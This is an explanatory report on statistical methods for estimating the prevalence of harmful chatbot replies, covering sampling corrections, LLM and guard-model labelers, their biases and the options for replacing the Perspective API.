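The calculation treats human labels as correct, and mistakes in them matter most in the low band. If readers wrongly judged 0.5% of its harmless replies harmful, they would add about 470 to the estimate, half of the band's total. Two people should therefore label these replies independently, even if the auditor can't arrange this for the others.

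### When people find nothing harmful

If none of the 500 low-scoring replies had been harmful, the variance formula would give zero for that band, as though the auditor knew that all 95,000 were harmless. A simple alternative is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit for the true rate at about 3 ÷ *n* when people read *n* randomly chosen messages and find no harm.

The rule comes from the chance that a random sample contains no harmful messages. If a share *p* of all messages is harmful, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for a sample of *n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. If people read 500 replies and find no harm, the limit is 0.6%, so the low band could still contain about 570 harmful replies, more than the 375 that the 0.7 threshold catches. To lower the limit to 95 replies, they would have to read 3,000 and find none harmful.

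*Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health chatbot, uses the rule to put an upper limit on how often the chatbot's safety system missed users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing what the automated systems had decided. For a sample of that size with no misses, the limit is 0.5% of all conversations. The share of at-risk users whom the system missed could be much higher. If 1% of conversations involved such a risk, and the system missed the risk in 0.5% of all conversations, it would have missed half of the conversations that involved a risk.

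The rule also assumes that readers would have recognised the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events whenever it reports none. This is a serious concern for chat logs because readers can miss covert toxicity, particularly if they saw each reply without the conversation around it.

### Combining predictions with human labels

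Score bands discard some information, because a reply scoring 0.29 counts the same as one scoring 0.01. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses every score. The auditor averages the scores over the whole log, measures how far they are off on a random labelled sample, and subtracts the error:

estimate = average score in the log − average of (score − human label) in the sample

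A human label counts as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the average score is 4.0% in the log and 4.1% in a sample of 1,000 replies, and people judge 1.8% of the sample harmful. The sample's scores are 2.3 percentage points too high on average, so the estimate for the log is 4.0 − 2.3, or 1.7%. This is lower than 1.8% because it corrects for the sample, which happened to have slightly higher scores than the log.

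The estimate is right on average however bad the scorer is, because the labelled sample measures the scorer's error on this log. The scorer's quality affects only the width of the interval. In the example with three bands, using flags at 0.7 as the predictions would narrow the interval from a random sample of 1,000 by only about 7%, because most of the harmful replies have no flag. A very poor scorer can make the interval wider than it would be with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, which can be zero.

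The basic method requires a random sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which also works when some messages were more likely than others to be selected for labelling. A model learns to predict the human label from the machine's labels and other facts about each message. The method then corrects the prediction for every message that people labelled:

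corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

Messages that nobody labelled keep their predicted value. In the low band of the worked example, each reply had a 1 in 190 chance of being sampled for labelling. If the model predicts 0.01 for every reply, a harmful reply in the sample gets a value of about 188 and a harmless one about −1.9. These values can't be read as probabilities for single replies, but the values for the whole band add up to 950, the same estimate as before. Egami and colleagues split the data into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others, so that no model is tested on the labels it was trained on.

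The method requires every message to have a chance of selection that is above zero and known to the auditor. Reading only flagged messages breaks this requirement, because unflagged ones then have no chance of selection.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using labels from the language model Flan-UL2. On one set of 500 texts labelled for toxicity, 56.6% of the model's labels were correct. Estimates of prevalence from these labels alone were 34.8 percentage points off, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. With 100 human labels added, the new method had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. The human labels alone did equally well on bias and coverage, and their typical error was 5.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the new method. The gain was larger on misinformation, where 77.6% of the model's labels were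 correct and the typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3.

These methods correct for how messages were chosen and for the machine's errors, but not for errors in the labels they treat as true. This matters when an LLM labels the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for daily estimates of how much of a platform's content breaks the rules. Machine scores set each item's chance of selection, and an LLM labels the selected items. If the LLM consistently mislabels some kinds of content, better sampling won't correct those errors, so the system also needs human labels to check the LLM.

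### Letting the scores choose what people label

Yue and Vance's Threadsafe method uses scores to predict human labels and to choose which messages people label. It uses the first tenth of the labels for a pilot covering messages with different scores and from different places in the conversation, then trains a model on these labels to predict the human label. Threadsafe then selects more messages in four waves and updates the model with the new labels after each wave.

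A message's chance of selection depends on how much it affects the result and how uncertain its label is. The uncertainty is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of harm. For a simple prevalence estimate, every message has the same effect on the result, so one with a predicted probability of 50% is about five times as likely to be chosen as one with 1%. This is Neyman's rule applied to single messages instead of bands. Because the model may give a harmful message a very low probability, Threadsafe chooses at least a tenth of each wave uniformly at random. The final estimate divides each correction by the message's chance of selection, as in design-based supervised learning. Yue and Vance prove that misleading scores therefore cannot bias an estimated total, though they can waste labels.

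They tested the method on collections in which people had already labelled every message, so the right answers were known. Most of the quantities they estimated were trends, such as how toxicity changes with the length of a discussion. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals with 250 labels and compares their widths for the main trends with 1,000 to 8,000 labels.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Threadsafe's interval width relative to the method's |
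|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

The other two methods chose messages uniformly at random here. Some trends depend heavily on a few messages, such as those in very short discussions, and a small random sample may contain hardly any of them. Threadsafe selects more of these messages.

Threadsafe had not been set up to estimate prevalence, but its coverage for prevalence was still at least 92%. The improvements in interval width in the table are for trends, and an auditor who wants only a prevalence should not expect as much. Harm was also much more common in the test data than in an ordinary chat log. The share of harmful messages ranged from 7.5% to 43%, and was 39% in the one collection of chatbot dialogues. In a log where one message in a thousand is harmful, 250 labelled messages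 might include very few harmful ones, however well the scores guide the selection.

### Reusing labels on later logs

A company that audits its chatbot every month may not want to pay for new labels each time. Wu and Resnick divide the problem into calibration and extrapolation. In calibration, people label a sample from one month, and the auditor fits a curve that converts each score into a probability of harm, then adds up these probabilities over all the messages to get that month's estimate. In extrapolation, the auditor estimates a later month from its scores alone, assuming that something about the scorer has stayed the same.

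One possible assumption is that the curve is stable, so a given score still means the same chance of harm. Another, which the Rogan–Gladen correction relies on, is that the error rates are stable, so harmful and harmless messages each get the same range of scores as before.

With the same scores and labels, the choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that, a month after the worked example, 1,000 replies score 0.7 or more instead of 500, while the middle band stays the same size. If the curve is stable, the three bands contain 750, 450 and 945 harmful replies, and prevalence rises from 1.8% to 2.1%. If recall and the false-positive rate at 0.7 are stable instead, the correction gives 4.2%, more than double the original prevalence.

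Wu and Resnick suggest thinking about what causes what. If the words of a message lead people to judge it harmful, a stable curve is more plausible, though not guaranteed. If an underlying condition produces the words, as a disease produces symptoms, stable error rates are more plausible. They consider toxicity on social media closer to the first case. An update to a chatbot's model could break both assumptions. If the update made harmful replies more polite, those replies would score lower than before, and replies with low scores would be more likely to be harmful.

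A wrong assumption distorts the estimate less when the scorer is better. In one simulation, Wu and Resnick deliberately made the wrong assumption. The true prevalence was 60%, and the estimate was 53% with a strong scorer and 24% with a weak one. They also suggest repeating the analysis with a second, independent scorer and preferring whichever assumption makes the two scorers' estimates agree.

Wu and Resnick tried the method on comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowd workers labelled 3,460 comments from August 2021, and Wu and Resnick used these labels to estimate toxicity in every week of 2022 from Perspective scores. The scores were too high on all three platforms, because fewer than half of the comments scoring 0.5 were toxic. In ToxicChat, by contrast, most toxic messages scored low. The curves also differed between platforms. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter's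 estimated toxicity was higher than Reddit's if the curve was assumed to be stable, but lower if the error rates were assumed to be stable.

In May 2022, during the study, Perspective began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick rescored the labelled comments and fitted a new curve. With the new curve, the estimates changed little after May, while those that assumed stable error rates fell sharply. A sudden lasting drop in toxicity on all three platforms is unlikely, so this favours assuming a stable curve for these data. An auditor can do the same with any new scorer by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled texts to rescore.

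### Why good agreement does not guarantee a correct trend

An auditor often wants to know whether harm is rising, or whether one group of users receives more of it than another. Yue and Vance prove that a labeler that agrees well with people can still lead to the wrong answer.

An LLM labeler with a good Cohen's kappa can still produce a false trend in the rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies in each of two months, and 500 are harmful in each. Over both months, the labeler finds 800 of the 1,000 harmful replies and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.79, which most researchers would consider good. If the errors are spread evenly, the flag rate is 5% in both months. If all the false flags fall in the second month, the rate rises from 4% to 6%. If all the misses also fall in the first month, it rises from 3% to 7%, and if the false flags are in the first month and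 the misses in the second, it falls from 7% to 3%. Kappa over the two months is 0.79 in every case because it doesn't depend on which month the errors are in.

The proof extends this reasoning to any trend that is a weighted sum of labels. Kappa and the flag rate together determine the number of correct and false flags. Placing those flags where they raise or lower the trend most gives its highest and lowest possible values, and moving one flag at a time produces nearly every value in between. In the 1.25 million news comments that Yue and Vance studied, human labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. A labeler with the same flag rate and a kappa of 0.9 could have reported anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65.

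This happened with Claude Haiku, though its kappa was only 0.25. In its labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 points per level, mainly because Haiku over-flagged comments containing "you", which are more common deeper in a discussion. Such errors can also distort comparisons between groups. Human labels clearly ranked 74 pairs of news sites by toxicity, and Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16 of them.

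Correcting for the overall error rates can make a false increase larger. In the two-month example with flag rates of 4% and 6%, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1.05%. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns the flag rates into 3.7% and 6.3%, so the false increase grows from 2 points to 2.5. This happens because the correction assumes the same error rates in both months, when in fact they differ. The correction had the same effect on Haiku's trend, increasing the rise from 0.93 points per level to 2.02.

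The proof shows what can happen, but most labelers will not have the worst possible errors. On six of the seven collections that Yue and Vance examined, labelers that agreed more with people tended to distort the reply-depth trend less. No labeler with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed any measured trend. But among seven LLMs set to flag as many comments as people did, the two with the highest agreement distorted the reply-depth trend the most, so agreement is a poor way to choose between similar labelers.

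A better check is to measure errors separately in each month or group. Yue and Vance also recommend looking only at messages that people judged harmless. If the labeler flags more of these in one month than in another, some of the apparent trend is probably false. It is safest to estimate the trend from human labels and use the machine's scores only to choose messages and improve precision. With 1,000 labels, Threadsafe could usually rule out Haiku's rise, but even with 8,000 it could not distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend at all.

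Comparing months in a chat log can require just as much labelling. An auditor who labels random samples would need about 9,000 messages from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in prevalence from 1.8% to 2.4%.

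## What can take the place of the Perspective API after 2026?

No available tool reproduces Perspective's scores, but several can screen a chat log. Detoxify is a free program trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI runs a free moderation service. Guard models are language models trained to judge whether a message or reply is safe. A general-purpose language model can also label messages if the auditor gives it a codebook.

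For most chatbot audits, a downloadable guard model or general-purpose model is the best starting point, because it can accept part of the conversation as input and the auditor can keep an exact copy. The auditor still needs to check its results against human labels from the log, since error rates vary widely between datasets.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Can the auditor fix the version? | Results on chatbot text |
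|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | One text | Scores for toxicity and narrower attributes | Yes, by saving the model | Missed about 95% of the context-dependent harm in DiaSafety |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Text and images | A flag and a score for each of 13 categories | Only while OpenAI offers that version | An older version caught 12% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat |
| Downloadable guard models | A message, or a message and its reply, often with a policy | Safe or unsafe, often with the category | Yes, by saving the model and the policy | Caught between half and 86% of harmful replies in prepared tests |
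| General language models | Anything that fits in the prompt | Whatever the prompt asks for | Yes if downloadable, otherwise until the company retires the model | 26% to 86% accuracy on Replika conversations |

### Detoxify and Jigsaw's idea of toxicity

Detoxify, made by a company called Unitary, is the closest substitute for Perspective. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* describes its three models, each trained on data from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. One of these models, listed as Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, has attributes much like Perspective's, including threat, insult and identity attack. Auditors can run Detoxify on their own computers, so private conversations don't have to go to an outside company.

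Detoxify's training labels came from Jigsaw's raters, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and shares many of Perspective's weaknesses. According to its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify's multilingual model covers only English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian, while Perspective covers 18 languages.

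An auditor who uses Detoxify should save the model files and record both the model and the release, because the name "Detoxify" alone does not fully identify the scorer. Unitary replaced the weights of its "unbiased" model in September 2021, according to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of scientific software.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's service covers more of the harm found in chat logs. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* lists 13 categories, which include advice on committing illegal acts, as well as the self-harm, sexual and violent content mentioned earlier.

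The guide also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Suppose two chatbots both refuse to explain how to make a weapon. One answers in five words, while the other explains the danger and suggests something safer. The second might have a higher flag rate even though its reply is more helpful. An auditor should therefore read a sample of flagged refusals before reporting a rate for the chatbot's replies.

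OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated version of its moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which users can request by name. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI offers the service only as omni-moderation-latest, a name under which the model may change. OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating, so the dated version is the better choice for an audit that will be repeated. However, nobody outside OpenAI can keep a copy, so the company could withdraw it as Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective.

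The dated version detects some categories much better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, so the comparison is rough. Even so, if the endpoint flags ten sexual messages for every threat in a log, the log may contain more than one threat for every ten sexual messages. The results date from September 2024, and OpenAI says only that the test data were public, so the results are weak evidence about chat logs in 2027.

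### Guard models and the policies they apply

Guard models were designed for chatbots, so they can judge a reply together with the message it answers. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes several of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a prompt or reply safe or unsafe and names any category it violates, and Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. WildGuard separately judges whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the chatbot refused. An auditor could use this last judgement to find refusals that another scorer has wrongly flagged.

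Some guard models, such as Google's ShieldGemma, let the auditor write the definition of harm. *AERIC* (2026) ran ShieldGemma on each prompt and reply under four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information) and used the highest of the four probabilities as the score. Each extra policy adds another chance of a false alarm, as does each extra piece of a split reply.

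Hartmann and colleagues consider a written policy an improvement because it makes clear what the scorer should measure. But they point out that whoever writes the prompt still chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no better than model versions. Two auditors could use the same guard model and measure different things. A custom policy, such as one against discouraging users from seeing their friends, also needs testing, since the model may have seen few examples of that harm in training.

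*RealGuard* (2026) compares several guard models on chatbot replies. The table gives their F1 on three of the five test sets and the average over all five, weighted by size.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.9% | 67.7% | 90.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.7% | 69.8% | 89.0% | 64.4% |
| WildGuard | 64.1% | 84.1% | 94.7% | 77.9% |
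| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 69.9% | 86.6% | 91.6% | 81.1% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 70.5% | 87.6% | 86.9% | 81.4% |

The newer Llama Guard was no better than the older one, and both missed nearly half of the harmful replies, while Roblox Guard caught 86%. Model size made little difference for Qwen3Guard. Its version with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, reached 79.2%.

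Scores varied as much with the choice of test set as with the choice of model. Llama Guard 3's F1 on XSTest, for example, was twice its F1 on SafeRLHF. We therefore can't predict from these results how well a guard model will do on a particular log. Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on how its middle category, for controversial content, is counted. The table uses the strict setting, which counts this category as harmful. Under the loose setting, the larger version's average falls to 78.8%.

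Tests on real conversations remain scarce. ToxicChat, from 2023, was still a standard test in 2026, and both *ConsisGuard* (2026) and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) use it. ToxicChat does not label chatbot replies. For those, *ConsisGuard* uses the same five test sets as *RealGuard*. Researchers assembled these sets to test safety rather than to represent ordinary traffic. Auditors also cannot treat guard models as interchangeable, because the models' flag rates differed widely on the therapy conversations described earlier.

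### Two comparisons with Perspective

*Optimus* compares Perspective and an older version of OpenAI's scorer with LLaMA-2-Chat, a general model that Meta had trained to refuse unsafe requests. Without training it further, the researchers gave it a conversation, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and counted a "no" as a toxic label. They averaged the results over ten wordings of the question to reduce the influence of any one.

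The best LLaMA-2 models had an average F1 of 90.3%, about 16 points above OpenAI's scorer and 20 above Perspective. But the evenly split test sets favour a labeler that flags many messages. The next table shows the results for offensive language. Its last two columns are calculated for a log in which 1% of messages are toxic, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate.

| Scorer | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | F1 in the test | Precision at 1% toxic | F1 at 1% toxic |
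|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 52.1% | 0.39% | 68.4% | 57% | 55% |
| OpenAI's scorer | 55.3% | 0.48% | 71.0% | 54% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, 13 billion parameters | 85.8% | 2.05% | 91.2% | 30% | 44% |

When 1% of messages are toxic, the order reverses, because LLaMA-2 wrongly flags about five times as many harmless messages as Perspective, and this matters far more when nearly all messages are harmless. LLaMA-2 would still be the better choice for selecting messages for people to read, because it finds many more of the toxic ones. It would be the worst of the three for reporting a flag rate that nobody will check by hand.

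The real false-positive rates would probably be higher for all of them. The harmless texts came from friendly conversations between crowd workers playing assigned characters, so few would have contained the angry or distressing material that causes false alarms.

The two commercial scorers had different weaknesses. Perspective caught only 20% of replies that ignored a danger to the user, while OpenAI's scorer caught 37%. Perspective did better on replies that agreed with something toxic, catching 84% compared with 70%, possibly because the text it scored included the user's toxic message. Larger models were not always better. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 had an F1 of 79.6% on offensive language, well below the 13-billion-parameter version.

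*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) reports an even worse result for Perspective. Six students labelled 11,498 social media posts and machine-written texts, many of them about minority groups. Perspective's accuracy was 50% on the 982 texts set aside for testing, compared with 70% to 78% for prompted language models and 79% for RoBERTa, a small model trained on about 10,000 of the labelled texts.

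Perspective's precision was 48%, and 47% of the texts were toxic, so its flags were hardly better than random picks. Part of the problem was the low threshold of 0.20, which Atil and colleagues chose using a separate set of 495 texts. At that threshold, Perspective flagged about three-quarters of the test texts. Flagging nothing would have been 53% accurate, so a higher threshold might have improved accuracy while missing more toxic texts. The texts were also unusually hard for Perspective, which is known to make errors on text about minorities. The result is weak evidence of how Perspective would perform on a log of homework questions, but it is a serious concern for a service where people often discuss identity.

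Like the small model trained on ToxicChat, RoBERTa had the advantage of training on labels from the same people whose labels it had to predict. A company that has already labelled several thousand messages could train its own scorer in the same way, but would have to retrain it whenever the chatbot or its users changed much.

### LLM labelers and the word "you"

General language models can process a whole conversation and apply almost any codebook. Moore and colleagues, for example, used one to apply 28 codes to chat logs involving delusions. These models can also make errors that an auditor would not think to look for.

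Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million news comments, and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if it contained "you" or a related word, such as "your". Among the comments that human raters judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

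Such flags made toxicity appear to rise with reply depth, as described in the previous section. To test whether the pronoun was responsible, Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of 60,668 comments. This removed two-thirds of the difference between Haiku's trend and the human trend.

Three obvious remedies for Haiku's error made it larger. Haiku's trend in this sample was initially 1.24 percentage points per level too high. Instructing Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the error to 1.50 points, and letting it reason at length increased it to 2.07. Including the comment being answered increased the error among replies in the full collection from 1.29 points to 1.59. An auditor therefore can't assume that more context or a more careful prompt will correct a labeler's bias.

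All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you", but the five open ones distorted the trend less than the two Claude models when each flagged as many comments as people did. Detoxify, an older and simpler scorer, was safer for this question because it over-flagged "you" by only a few percentage points and its trend was nearly flat.

Yue and Vance did not find the same problem in chatbot conversations. They tested Haiku on 78,874 turns from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Safe turns containing "you" were no more likely to be flagged than other safe turns, perhaps because the word is so common when two parties are talking. At every stage of these dialogues, more than half of the safe turns addressed the other party. However, safe turns with three or more words like "you" were flagged more often than those with none.

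An auditor therefore has no reason to assume that the word "you" inflates a chatbot's flag rate. But this evidence comes from one collection of provocative dialogues, so the bias could still appear in other logs or with other labelers.

Haiku's labels were also unreliable for trends in these dialogues. Human labels showed the share of unsafe turns rising by 1.02 percentage points per turn, while Haiku's labels showed no rise. Part of this difference arose because Haiku was judging toxicity and the human raters had judged safety. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku about safety and showed it the previous turn, its labels showed a rise of 0.52 points, about half the human figure. A company that used such a labeler to check whether its chatbot gets worse in long conversations could wrongly conclude that it does not.

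Other features of chat logs, such as refusals, mentions of suicide or pasted quotations, might have the effect that "you" has in news comments. The auditor can test each feature with the earlier check, by taking the messages that people judged harmless and comparing the flag rates of those with and without it.

### Joining old and new figures

Changing the scorer can change the flag rate far more than any real change in the conversations. The news comments labelled for Yue and Vance's study show how much:

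| Labeler | Share of news comments flagged |
|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 7.6% |
| Detoxify, threshold of 0.6 | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on a 5% sample) | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% |

A news site's flag rate would rise almost sixfold if it replaced Detoxify with Haiku. The wording of the question also affects the rate. On a set of Reddit conversations, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments when asked about toxicity and 14.8% when asked about hate speech.

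A fixed conversion factor can't reliably translate one classifier's flag rates into another's. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged about a third more user turns than OpenAI's scorer did, but about a quarter fewer chatbot turns. A factor calculated from user turns would therefore adjust the rate for chatbot turns in the wrong direction.

Auditors can make the figures comparable by rescoring the old messages with the new scorer, as they would after an update to Perspective itself. Suppose Perspective flagged 1.0% of a chatbot's replies in November 2026 and a new scorer flags 3.0% in February 2027. If the new scorer flags 2.8% of the November replies, the rate has changed little, from 2.8% to 3.0%. If it flags 3.5% of them, the rate has fallen. Auditors can do this after Perspective closes, as long as they still have the November text.

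Rescoring removes the difference between the scorers, but the new scorer's error rates may still differ between the two months, so the auditor also needs human labels from each month. A company that has to delete old conversations should first label a sample and keep the resulting estimate of prevalence. Anyone who still has access to Perspective can also use it to score a set of labelled messages before 31 December, which will make later comparisons easier.

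The archive of 5.9 million scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published is useful for checking older results and comparing scorers on public datasets. It contains scores and record identifiers but no texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Nor can the archive be used to convert between two scorers' results on a private chat log, where the scorers may differ in other ways than on the public datasets. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using it only as a historical reference. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers that researchers can download.

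### Does research need a public successor?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should own their measurement tools. They list ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, and the table pairs each requirement with a problem that Perspective's users faced.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of the model, data and metric | Jigsaw retrained the model without notice |
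| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working | Researchers used it for incivility and hate speech |
| Contextuality | Information on the speaker, the target and the conversation | It scored each text alone |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Jigsaw adjusted scores to an evenly split dataset |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language | German text scored too high |
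| Independence | Open-source code, separate from any company and from what it evaluates | Developers filtered and graded models with the same tool |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions | Outsiders could not trace the causes of bias |
| Legitimacy | A definition agreed with the people affected, with disagreements kept on record | One company set the definition |
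| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published corrections | Jigsaw kept no public log of what each update changed |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | The service closes because one company is ending it |

By their assessment, no available classifier is both reproducible and valid in this sense. Individual auditors can meet some of the requirements by saving the model and prompt, stating what they are measuring and testing each language separately, but they cannot easily provide independent oversight or long-term funding.

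Some of the requirements also conflict. A scorer that takes in the speaker's identity and the whole conversation needs more personal data than Perspective did, and publishing details about the raters could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also acknowledge that research grants usually end long before such a tool would stop needing maintenance, but they do not estimate the cost.

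They ask Jigsaw to release its model versions, labelling guidelines and remaining score distributions, and to consider funding the transition or handing the project to another group. As a precedent, they cite Meta, which transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. They also want three academic associations to set up a permanent working group that could look after tools like the Perspective API.

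Jigsaw, by contrast, sees less demand for a standalone tool now that AI is more capable. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant agrees, writing that customers now sort posts with a language model and that it can do everything Perspective did and adapt to each community. Another found the model they had tried no longer adequate and had essentially no other toxicity tool. These posts are too few to show how common either experience is.

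Both views can be right, because moderators and researchers need different things. A language model that adapts to one community's rules may well be better than Perspective at helping moderators catch bad posts. But researchers comparing chatbots over several years need a measure that stays the same, and comparison is harder when every user adapts the tool. Falling demand from publishers is therefore a good reason for Jigsaw to close a commercial service, but weak evidence that researchers can do without a shared one.

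It may still be better to build a shared collection of chatbot conversations, labelled by people under several definitions, before building a single public scorer. A fixed model would gradually get worse at detecting harmful content as new insults and new kinds of harm appeared. With a shared collection, researchers could test any scorer and replace it when they found a better one. The collection's maintainers would have to withhold part of it and add new conversations regularly, because language models trained on the public part could learn the labels.
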